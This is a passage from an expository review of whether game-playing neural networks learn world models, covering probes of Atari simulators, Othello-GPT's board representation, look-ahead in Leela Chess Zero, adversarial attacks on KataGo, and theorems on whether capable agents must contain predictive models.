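The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score don't show what the simulators learned, because a probe can read both equally well from raw pixels. The results for the ball are more informative. An R² of 0.85 for its horizontal position means a typical error of √0.15, or 39 percent of the standard deviation. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere across a field about 144 pixels wide, that is about 16 pixels, roughly the width of the paddle. For the ball's height, the error is about 65 percent of the standard deviation. More flexible probes raised the R² for horizontal position to 0.91 in both simulators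 but barely improved it for height in IRIS. In Pong, whose screen is much simpler, linear probes reached 0.97 and 0.98 for the ball.

The comparison with an untrained network is of limited help because that network is easy to outperform. Its probe could not even find the paddle, which is easy to find in the raw pixels, so the untrained network must have lost or badly scrambled nearly everything in the image.

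In IRIS, probes of the image compressor, which turns each frame into codes separately, already scored 0.83 for the ball's column, and the transformer raised this by only 0.02. The probes are therefore mostly measuring the compressor. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles change over time and acknowledges that probes on single frames can't fully test this. None of the probes tested for speed or direction, so they would not reveal an error in a simulator that represented the ball's position perfectly but sent it the wrong way off the paddle.

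Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses what the probes found, by pushing the activity in one layer along the direction of a probe's weights:

h′ = h + αŵ

where ŵ is the probe's direction and α is the size of the push. The larger the push, the more the predicted codes for the next frame changed, with a correlation of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the simulator uses the representation. But a larger push in almost any direction that affects the output would probably change it more, so the obvious control is to repeat the test with random directions. The paper reports no such control for the interventions, although it has several for the probes. Bush and colleagues did run one in Sokoban, where random changes worked surprisingly often.

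The measure also doesn't show how the prediction changed. If IRIS uses the probe's direction to represent the ball's column, a push should move the ball sideways in the next frame, by an amount that depends on α, and leave everything else in place. Zhang could have checked this by turning the predicted codes back into a picture. At the largest push reported, the effect for the ball was only about a sixteenth of the effect for the paddle, so the ball may hardly have moved.

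### Simulators that people can play

Since 2025, the most impressive learned simulators have been ones that a person can play like a game. They show how accurately a network can model a complicated game by learning to predict video, though they don't show what an agent learns from reward.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. To test its simulator, they had a human player attempt 16 tasks inside it with mouse and keyboard, such as digging a pit, building a wall, and looking away from an object and back.

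| Simulator | Length of past play it can use | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 seconds | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (small) | 1.6 seconds | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | 1.6 seconds | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 seconds | 14 of 16 |

A simulator can't easily pass this test just by producing plausible video. When the player placed a few blocks, the large version of Oasis soon filled in whole structures that the player had never built. Such structures are common in recordings of Minecraft, so the video looked right but did not follow from the player's actions. In Dreamer 4, the blocks stayed where the player put them. However, items in the inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time, and the simulator could not use anything that had happened more than 9.6 seconds earlier.

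The researchers also tested how well the simulator responds to actions by having it generate 16 frames from recorded actions and comparing them with the real video. They trained Dreamer 4 on all the video but only some of the actions, and scored it on a scale from 0 percent (trained with no actions) to 100 percent (trained with all of them). With 100 hours of actions, it scored 85 percent on one standard measure of image similarity and 100 percent on another. When it was trained with actions only from Minecraft's ordinary world, it still scored 76 and 80 percent in the game's two other worlds, which have different landscapes and blocks. It had evidently learned something general about what the controls do, rather than only memorizing how familiar scenes change. However, 16 frames last only 0.8 seconds, and measures of image similarity give little weight to small objects.

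Dreamer 4 then trained an agent inside this simulator without letting it play the real game. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. It did better than agents that only imitated the human recordings, especially on the harder steps, so the simulator was accurate enough to practice in. Hafner and colleagues also tried to prevent the kind of exploitation that happened in Doom. They penalized the agent for straying far from behavior it had learned from people, which kept it closer to situations covered by the simulator's training data. They also kept the simulator from using the agent's current task in its predictions, because the simulator might otherwise have learned that players who are looking for diamonds tend to find them.

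They left Google DeepMind's Genie 3 out of the comparison because it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button. Its successor, Genie 4, generates worlds from text and images, and Google DeepMind calls it the company's most interactive world model so far (*Genie 4*). *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to subscribers on November 18. Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026).

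Other recent systems have the same problem. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) reports that objects and layouts may drift drastically after extended interaction. Small errors add up because each new frame builds on earlier generated ones. If a simulator generates 20 frames a second, has a 99.9 percent chance of getting each one right, and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of still being right is about 82 percent after 10 seconds and 30 percent after a minute.

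Published tests rarely last long enough to measure whether a simulator stays accurate over time. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) notes that most use clips of only 5 to 10 seconds, and it introduces a longer test of whether a simulator follows actions, keeps a stable picture, obeys physics and remembers places. *ABot-World-0* (2026) includes runs lasting hours and even days but judges them by inspection, and its controlled test of accumulating visual errors lasted 60 seconds. *StrideWorld* (2026) tests whether scenes hold their shape and actions have consistent effects. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that scores from different tests are hard to compare because the simulators accept different kinds of action. It also warns that a simulator can produce a scene that looks right while its underlying state is wrong.

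In an invented world, there is often no true state to compare the simulator with. If a player leaves a generated castle and returns to find an extra tower, the simulator is inconsistent, but neither version is the correct one because there is no real castle. Atari games allow a stricter test, because the console's memory contains the true position of every object. An experimenter could start a simulator and the real Space Invaders from the same frames, send both the same actions, and count the steps until an invader in the simulator is out of place by more than its own width. If a shot takes 30 steps to reach its target, a simulator that reaches this error after 15 steps can't predict whether the shot will hit.

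## Othello, chess and Go: board representations, look-ahead and their limits

Networks trained on board games usually receive lists of moves or board positions instead of pixels, but researchers have used them to improve tests of whether a network has a model of the game or only knows surface regularities. The true state of a board is easy to write down, and an experimenter can set up any position, including ones that no legal game could reach.

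### Decoding a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times in a game, so a list of the squares played doesn't directly show which moves are legal next.

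Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in a list of Othello moves. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000 championship games. Each of the 60 playable squares was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that B4 is next to C4, or that there was a board at all. Othello-GPT is not an agent in the usual sense, since it receives no reward.

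The random-game version's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorized games, the researchers trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02 percent.

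The researchers then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of at least 20.4 percent. Probes that were small neural networks had an error rate of 1.7 percent in the best layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 25 percent of the time, so the low error rate must come mostly from what the network learned in training.

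The more important experiment tested whether Othello-GPT uses this board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe reported a different color for one disc, then let the network finish its prediction. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Measured against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. When the researchers repeated this with boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have seen those boards in training, so it must have been applying something general about which arrangements of discs make a move legal.

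### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were 99.6 percent accurate in the best layer, compared with 75 percent for linear probes of black and white.

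Labeling each disc "black" or "white" gives the same information as labeling it "mine" or "yours", as long as one knows whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and white otherwise. No weighted sum of ownership and turn can separate the black cases from the white ones, so a linear probe can't recover color from those two variables. The poor probe results from Atari agents trained on reward may have a similar explanation.

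The simpler code also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the network's activity, much as in the Sokoban experiments. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

A high probe score can be misleading in Othello, because guessing each disc's color from who placed it, ignoring later color changes, is often right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used this guess as a baseline. The linear black-and-white probe scored below the baseline, so it is no evidence that the network tracks color changes. The linear probe for ownership, however, closed 92 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven other language models trained on Othello also learned the layout of the board.

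There is a good case that Othello-GPT has a world model, in the sense of a state representation, under the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed. A simple map recovers the board from the model's internal state, the board is hard to recover from the moves alone, and changing the represented board changes the output in the expected way.

But the network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer with all 64 squares right and the first with the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and more often so toward the end. By then few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a cruder cue may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors compared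 with 1.988. Nanda and colleagues therefore suspect that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, only some of which depend on the full board.

The network also becomes less reliable toward the end of the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rose to 7.1 percent by move 58. The 0.01 percent error rate counts only the highest-ranked move. They also used linear probes on the network's activity to tell whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke: playing on an occupied square, trapping nothing, or playing out of turn. So the network distinguishes legal from illegal moves, even though it sometimes gives illegal moves some probability. Cao and colleagues did not test whether that information affects its predictions.

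### A board computed by local rules

Knowing that the network has a board does not explain how it computes one. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, concluded that it probably uses a large number of separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One of them is roughly this:

If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then shift B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs".

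The rule is often right, because a disc at A4 may well have trapped the discs beside it. But it also applies when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and then it shifts the model's representation of the board toward the wrong state until later layers correct the mistake.

The step from board to legal moves looks similar. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, such as a line of opposing discs ending in one's own. Lin and colleagues searched three of the middle layers and, for 75.2 percent of these patterns, found a neuron that almost perfectly detected either the pattern alone or a group of patterns, including that one, that make the same move legal. Other neurons responded mostly to how many moves had been played. This is a sensible shortcut, since corners can't be legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal later.

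To find such rules automatically, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, with at most four yes-or-no questions in a row about the board and the last move. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced those neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

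They also removed the neurons for one pattern at a time. Outside the center of the board, this cut a move's probability to less than 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76 percent of cases where a different pattern did. The tenfold difference supports the rules, but the low 7.7 percent figure suggests that the network has other ways to reach the same answer. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the circuits for changing the discs' color don't consist of such rules.

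Whether a collection of local rules counts as a model depends on how one defines "model". If a model has to be a short general procedure, Othello-GPT probably doesn't have one. A person who knows how to play applies one idea, trapping a line of discs, to every square and direction, but the network seems to have learned each case separately. Lin and colleagues suggested that this might also explain its rare mistakes, since its rules may not cover some unusual arrangements.

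Readers who commented on the post by Lin and colleagues thought this standard unfair, because the internals of almost any fast parallel computation look like a collection of local rules. An ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, and if they all ran at once, the loop that generated them would no longer be visible. Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time. The network's design also matters, because the Sokoban agent was built to apply the same weights to every square, whereas Othello-GPT had to learn even which squares are neighbors.

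A network can represent the board accurately even if its method of updating the board is clumsy. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery of the board to hearing someone call out legal moves and then finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the game. In this analogy, the editing experiments moved a seed and changed the calls, and the local rules describe how the seeds get moved. So it seems right to call this a model of the board's present state, though a patchy one whose errors are hard to predict from the rules of Othello.

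### Two routes to the same position

Editing experiments require access to a network's activity. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents tests that need only the network's predictions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues first observe that predicting one legal move at a time can be too easy a test.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a version of Connect Four to show that a program can nearly always suggest legal moves without any information about the board. In this version, players drop discs into columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row, so the legality of a move depends only on how many discs are in each column. A program that ignores the game and gives all seven columns equal probability can suggest an illegal move only once a column is full. If each column holds 1,000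 discs, the program's suggestions are legal in more than 99 percent of states.

A smaller version shows how the tests work. Suppose there are two columns, each with room for three discs.

| Moves so far | Discs in columns 1 and 2 | Legal next moves | Can the next two moves both be column 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 or 2 | Yes |
| 2, 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 or 2 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 or 2 | No |

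The first two rows reach the same position by different routes, so a network with a model of the board should allow exactly the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues call this compression. The last row reaches a different position, but the legal next moves are the same because both columns are still open. A network with a model of the board should allow "1, 1" after the first two rows but reject it after the last, where column 1 runs out of room on the second move. They call this distinction.

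The network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1 percent. To score distinction for positions A and B, the researchers look at the shortest continuations that are legal from A but not from B. Recall is the share of these that the network accepts after A and rejects after B. Precision is the share of continuations accepted after A and rejected after B that are in fact legal from A but not from B. To score compression, the researchers sample up to 30 continuations that the network accepts after one route to a position, and they count a failure if it rejects any of them after the other route.

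They applied the tests to the two networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained.

| Othello network | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-game network did almost perfectly, which agrees with the editing experiments. The championship network practically never treated two routes to a position alike.

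The tests are somewhat unfair to the championship network. It learned to predict expert play, and experts would almost never choose some legal moves, so it may have good reason to give those moves less than 1 percent probability. The order of the opening moves may also reveal something about the players' style. But neither point explains the other result, in which Vafa and colleagues let the networks play out games and replaced some of their chosen moves with other legal ones. With 1 percent of moves replaced, only 66 percent of the championship network's games stayed legal throughout. If a game lasts about 60 moves, some 55 percent of games would have had no replacement, so roughly a quarter of the games with a replacement stayed legal. With 10 percent of moves replaced, only 5 percent of all its games stayed legal. The random-game network kept 99 percent of its games legal even with half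 the moves replaced.

Earlier probes had indicated that the championship network represented the board less accurately. The best of them got 9.4 percent of squares wrong, an average of six per board, compared with about one for the random-game network. The cause is less clear. Random play leads to strange positions that experts avoid, which would force a network to learn the rules instead of common patterns, but the random-game network also trained on about 180 times as many games. Training both networks on equal numbers of games would help separate the two explanations.

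This matters for Atari agents because they learn mostly from their own play, which gets more skilled and less varied as training goes on. In that respect their experience comes to resemble championship games, although random actions during training add some variety.

### What the networks fall back on in new tasks

A network might represent the board accurately when predicting moves but not use that representation when it learns another task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by giving trained networks small, artificial tasks. For each task, they randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 examples, and recorded its answers for other move sequences. Because the labels are random, the examples don't determine the answer for a board the network hasn't seen. But a network that uses its board representation should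 at least give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board. Across many tasks, its answers for different boards should not consistently match.

A network of the same general type as Othello-GPT, trained to predict Othello moves, scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The same network without any Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves therefore did not make the network more likely to use the board in these tasks, and it made the network more likely to treat different boards as the same.

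The boards the network failed to tell apart often had the same legal moves. The score for telling boards apart was 0.458 when their legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed, and four other types of network showed the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network to output the whole board. Its boards were often wrong, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. The network had recovered enough of the board for the task it originally learned, but little more. Agents trained on reward similarly seem to encode facts mainly to the extent that those facts affect reward.

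But the same study contains evidence that Othello training taught the networks something reusable about the board. When the researchers trained networks to predict which color had more discs, the one already trained on Othello was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from scratch. The answer depends on the colors of all the discs, not on which moves are legal. The random labels may be a harsher test than they seem, because the network's activity also encodes the order of the moves, and 100 arbitrary examples do little to make it rely on the board rather than that order.

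Outside board games, Vafa and colleagues took a network that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly and trained it to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, and they implied a different law of gravity for each sample of solar systems, none of them Newton's. Accurate prediction of what happens next is therefore weak evidence that a network has found the underlying laws, even when those laws are simple.

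### Chess: concepts and later moves

Othello-GPT represents the present board, but a chess player also has to consider future moves. In the best-known early work probing a chess network, McGrath and colleagues tracked which chess concepts they could read from AlphaZero at each layer and stage of training. AlphaZero is DeepMind's program that learns chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Nanda and colleagues summarize this work as finding interpretable representations of chess concepts. AlphaZero's designers gave it the board and the rules, so it didn't have to discover them as Othello-GPT did. The concepts also describe the current position, so finding them is not evidence of look-ahead.

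Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such forecasts in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess program based on a neural network. They studied the part that suggests moves in a single pass, without searching through possible games. This part keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for signs of a future move on the squares it would involve.

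The test positions were tactical puzzles with one best line of play, where it is hard to find the right first move without considering later ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. As with the box routes in Sokoban, a simple probe could not easily calculate this move from the present position.

To test whether Leela uses this information, the researchers replaced the activity on individual squares and measured how much Leela's choice of first move changed. The effects were unusually large for squares where later moves in the line would land, even though no piece may yet have moved there. The researchers also found attention heads, the components that carry information between squares, that moved information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones, as one would expect if the network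 chooses its first move because of what that move makes possible later.

This is stronger evidence of look-ahead than anything from the Atari agents, and it shows that a network can look ahead without a loop. The Deep Q-Network also computes its output in one pass, so its design alone doesn't rule out look-ahead. But Leela's training encourages look-ahead much more. It follows AlphaZero's method, which trains the network to imitate the choices of a search through possible games, while a Deep Q-Network gets no such examples.

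The result also comes from positions selected to require look-ahead, so it doesn't show how often Leela relies on it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that look-ahead varied greatly with the position. In some cases the network processed information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and it seemed to consider several lines of play.

A network may look ahead and still choose a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether the look-ahead fails in them or works but is overridden. The paper argues that it works, but that learned preferences for certain moves override the line the network has found. An experimenter would therefore miss the look-ahead by checking only the final move, or expect a better move by checking only the probes.

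### Go: a gap that search did not close

A Go program's network can badly misjudge positions even when the program has a perfect model of the rules. In Go, players surround territory by placing stones on a grid, and they capture a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human, combines a trained network with a search that applies the real rules to possible future moves.

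Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, and it found a strategy based on groups of stones that form a circle. KataGo did not detect the danger to such a group until it was too late to save it. The strategy could win even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions before each move. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

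KataGo's search uses the actual rules of Go, so it could not have been wrong about what a move does to the board. The error was in how its network evaluated certain positions and chose moves to examine. People who know the rules can tell whether a group of any shape is in danger by checking the empty points around it. KataGo's network evidently learned a way of judging groups that works for the shapes that normally arise in its games but not for large circles. Searching further doesn't necessarily help, because the network guides the search and evaluates the positions at the end of it. MuZero had a similar weakness in Atari, where its predictions were most accurate for the actions it was already likely to take.

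These positions are too unusual to tell us much about KataGo's strength in normal play, where it still beats every human. But normal play had given no sign of the gap, which was found only by an opponent trained to look for one. Game agents that nobody has tested in this way may also have gaps that normal play doesn't reveal.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. A retrained attacker won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developers added positions from that attacker too, another attacker, which used larger circular groups, still won 56 percent against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The network had apparently learned to handle the kinds of circular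 groups in its training without learning the general rule that covers them all. The tests end with the May 2024 version, so they don't show whether later training had removed the weakness by 2026.

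## Theorems on when a capable agent must contain a world model

Researchers have to examine networks like KataGo's one at a time. A theorem could save them much of that work if it proved that any agent that plays well enough must contain a model of its game. Attempts at such a theorem go back more than fifty years.

### Good regulators and robots without models

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that anything that controls a system well has to be a model of it. In one of their examples, which resembles Space Invaders, a hunter shoots at a pheasant as it flies past. The bird's angle, the wind and the light differ each time. The regulator is whatever in the hunter's brain controls the shot, and it is a good regulator if every shot hits.

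For the proof, they measured success by how little the outcome varies, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each outcome. A regulator that produces one outcome five times in six and another one time in six has an entropy of 0.65 bits, and one that always produces the same outcome has an entropy of 0. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same situation in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome, so the best regulator never does this. It might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex" and exclude it. The regulators that remain follow a fixed rule from situations to responses, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model.

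This is a very weak sense of "model". The rule "fire when the invader is 30 pixels short of the cannon's column" qualifies because it is a fixed rule from situations to responses. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2024) points out that in some setups a regulator that does the same thing in every situation would qualify too. So would a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, because an outcome can have low entropy without being desirable.

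*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system. The proof also shows only that a good regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state and then acts on it, not that the regulator does this internally. Wentworth proved a stronger result for a regulator that must store information now and use it later. If the regulator must store as little as possible, and later information can determine which of many different problems it faces, the best summary to store is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's state. The Breakout agent that Suau and colleagues trained on partly blacked-out frames was in a similar position, and it did store the ball's direction. But the Deep Q-Network stores nothing from one decision to the next, so Wentworth's result doesn't apply to it.

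In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks argued, by contrast, that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior can come from a direct loop between perception and action. An outfielder who runs to a fly ball by keeping the angle of gaze steady is using such a loop. Kirsh replied in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), granting that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning but arguing that explaining perception, learning and control still requires representations.

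### Offering an agent a choice

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model, however its designers built it. This model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They acknowledge that the success of model-free agents has largely supported Brooks's view.

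Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, each of which requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next moment or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example, a robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

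The agent receives a goal along with its observations. Its failure rate, δ, limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

This must hold for every goal of up to n steps.

The experimenter finds P by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firing from a certain position hits 30 percent of the time. The agent must return to that position and fire ten times. It can aim for at most r hits or for more than r hits, and its first move shows its choice, say left for the first bet and right for the second. With r = 2, the chance of at most two hits is 38 percent, so the best agent moves right. With r = 3, the chance of at most three hits is 65 percent, so it moves left. The best agent would switch between r = 2 and r = 3 only if the hit rate were between about 26 and 36 percent, so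 the experimenter learns roughly how likely a hit is without looking inside the agent.

Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a complete predictive model. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit for several cases.

| Probability of the event | Failure rate | Goals of up to 101 steps | Goals of up to 10,001 steps |
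|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.00045 |

Perhaps the most surprising result is in the second row, where an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must still have learned a fairly accurate model if it can do this for very long goals. In the last row, where goals have 101 steps, the guarantee allows an error for a rare event of more than four times the event's probability, so even a perfect agent may have learned almost nothing about it.

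If an event is certain or impossible, the formula gives an error of zero. One of the two bets then can't be won, and an agent with any failure rate below 1 has to take the other. Atari games are deterministic, so an agent that could pursue arbitrary goals in one, even badly, would have to get every transition right.

### What the experiment and its critics add

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on recordings of random behavior, and agents trained on longer recordings could handle longer goals. The recovered model's average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the longest goal length at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 4 percent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered model's accuracy,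 but the procedure still worked. This suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary. The experiment is only weak evidence that the procedure would work for a video game, because this environment has at most 2,000 transition probabilities to recover.

They also proved that an agent needs no such model if it is optimal only for goals that it must reach with its next action. Suppose firing is the action most likely to reach some state at the next step. The best agent fires whether the chances of success are 90 percent for firing and 80 percent for the other actions, or 2 percent and 1 percent. We can infer from its choices which action is best, but we can't put a bound on any single probability.

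One objection is that few agents pursue goals like "hit at most three times in ten". *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calls this class of goals unnatural. Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small subset of possible goals, and that other sets of simple tasks would probably work too.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, supports them on this point with simple bets instead of complicated goals, though the bets are still artificial. The agent chooses between making an event happen r times in a row and making it fail to happen s times in a row, which amounts to comparing P^r with (1 − P)^s, where P is the event's probability. If P is 0.3, the best agent prefers three misses in a row (0.34) to one hit, but prefers one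 hit to four misses in a row (0.24). Those two choices alone place P between about 0.28 and 0.32.

### Random policies and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and always observes the full state. Many game agents choose actions at random according to learned probabilities, and the screen can leave out part of the game's state. Cifuentes removed both assumptions.

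For agents that act at random, the failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and P cannot be inferred from its choices. The limit on the error is also looser. For an event with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.4 and goals of up to 201 steps, it is about 0.12, compared with 0.06 in the original theorem.

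The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can tell that it has reached them. Since there is no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the right state as often as the bet requires. Moving at random is therefore an optimal strategy, and the agent's only real decision is which bet to take at the start.

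Cifuentes acknowledges that an agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, because if all states look alike, an agent can be optimal for such goals without any information about what its actions do. Both limits matter for video games, where a player usually has to make something visible happen before time runs out. So the extension doesn't show that an agent playing from pixels must track the parts of the game it can't see.

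### An agent with only one score

These results don't apply to the Space Invaders agent, so they don't show that it has a predictive model. Its network has no input for a goal, so nobody can ask it to hit an invader at most three times in ten, and its training didn't reward it for learning how.

The proof that general agents must have a world model doesn't show that the Space Invaders agent lacks one, because it doesn't rule out models in narrower agents. The Sokoban agents were also trained for a single purpose, and their weights still encoded what a push does to a box. The theorem about immediate goals doesn't show that the Space Invaders agent lacks a model either, since its training also counted later rewards.

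Harwood, Faustino and Altair calculated how much an agent with a single reward must know. They imagine an observer who considers all possible environments with N states and m actions equally likely, and then learns which policy earns the most reward. They prove that the observer gains exactly

N log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. With three states and two actions there are 2³ = 8 possible policies. Each is the best one in an equal share of the environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment that suits one policy into an environment that suits another. Learning the best policy therefore rules out seven-eighths of the environments, a gain of 3 bits. But a full description of such an environment consists of 12 independent probabilities, and 3 bits can't even determine one of them precisely.

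With the six actions of Space Invaders, the formula gives about 2.6 bits per state, which is exactly enough to identify the best action and the most that any fixed policy could carry. This is a useful measure of how little information one goal requires, though an actual Atari agent isn't optimal and its game isn't a random draw from all possible games. Every optimal player has information about its game in this sense, but the claim that an agent predicts an invader's path is much stronger.

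The Deep Q-Network also outputs value estimates, which contain more information than its choice of action. If they were exact, an observer who knew the rewards could subtract the immediate reward from an action's value and divide by γ to get the value of the next state. In a deterministic game where no two states had the same value, this would identify the next state. So perfect value estimates could imply a predictive model even for an agent with one goal. But the real estimates were too high, and many different screens in Space Invaders probably have nearly the same value, so small errors would make those screens impossible to tell apart.

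Another theorem seems better suited to the altered Atari games. Richens and colleagues describe an earlier proof by two of them, Richens and Everitt, that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Most of the Atari agents did badly after even small changes, so they don't meet this condition. Their failures don't prove that they lacked a causal model, because the theorem covers only agents that adapt successfully.

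### A model in the policy or in the network

The theorem by Richens and colleagues uses a behavioral definition, under which an agent has a world model if someone who knows its goals can work out the environment from its choices. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg instead define a model by the network's internal activity. A lookup table, like the one in the tic-tac-toe program, would pass the behavioral test if it listed the right move for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, writing that they have proved that a world model exists in the agent's policy, "not its specific use".

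They also argue that the model must be present in the network's activations, because the policy is a function of them. That is true of the network as a whole, but the activations need not contain the whole model at any one moment. The experimenter assembles it from the answers to many separate questions. To answer each one, the network's activations need only enough information to choose between two bets. The rest can stay in the weights, possibly as a large collection of local rules like those in Othello-GPT.

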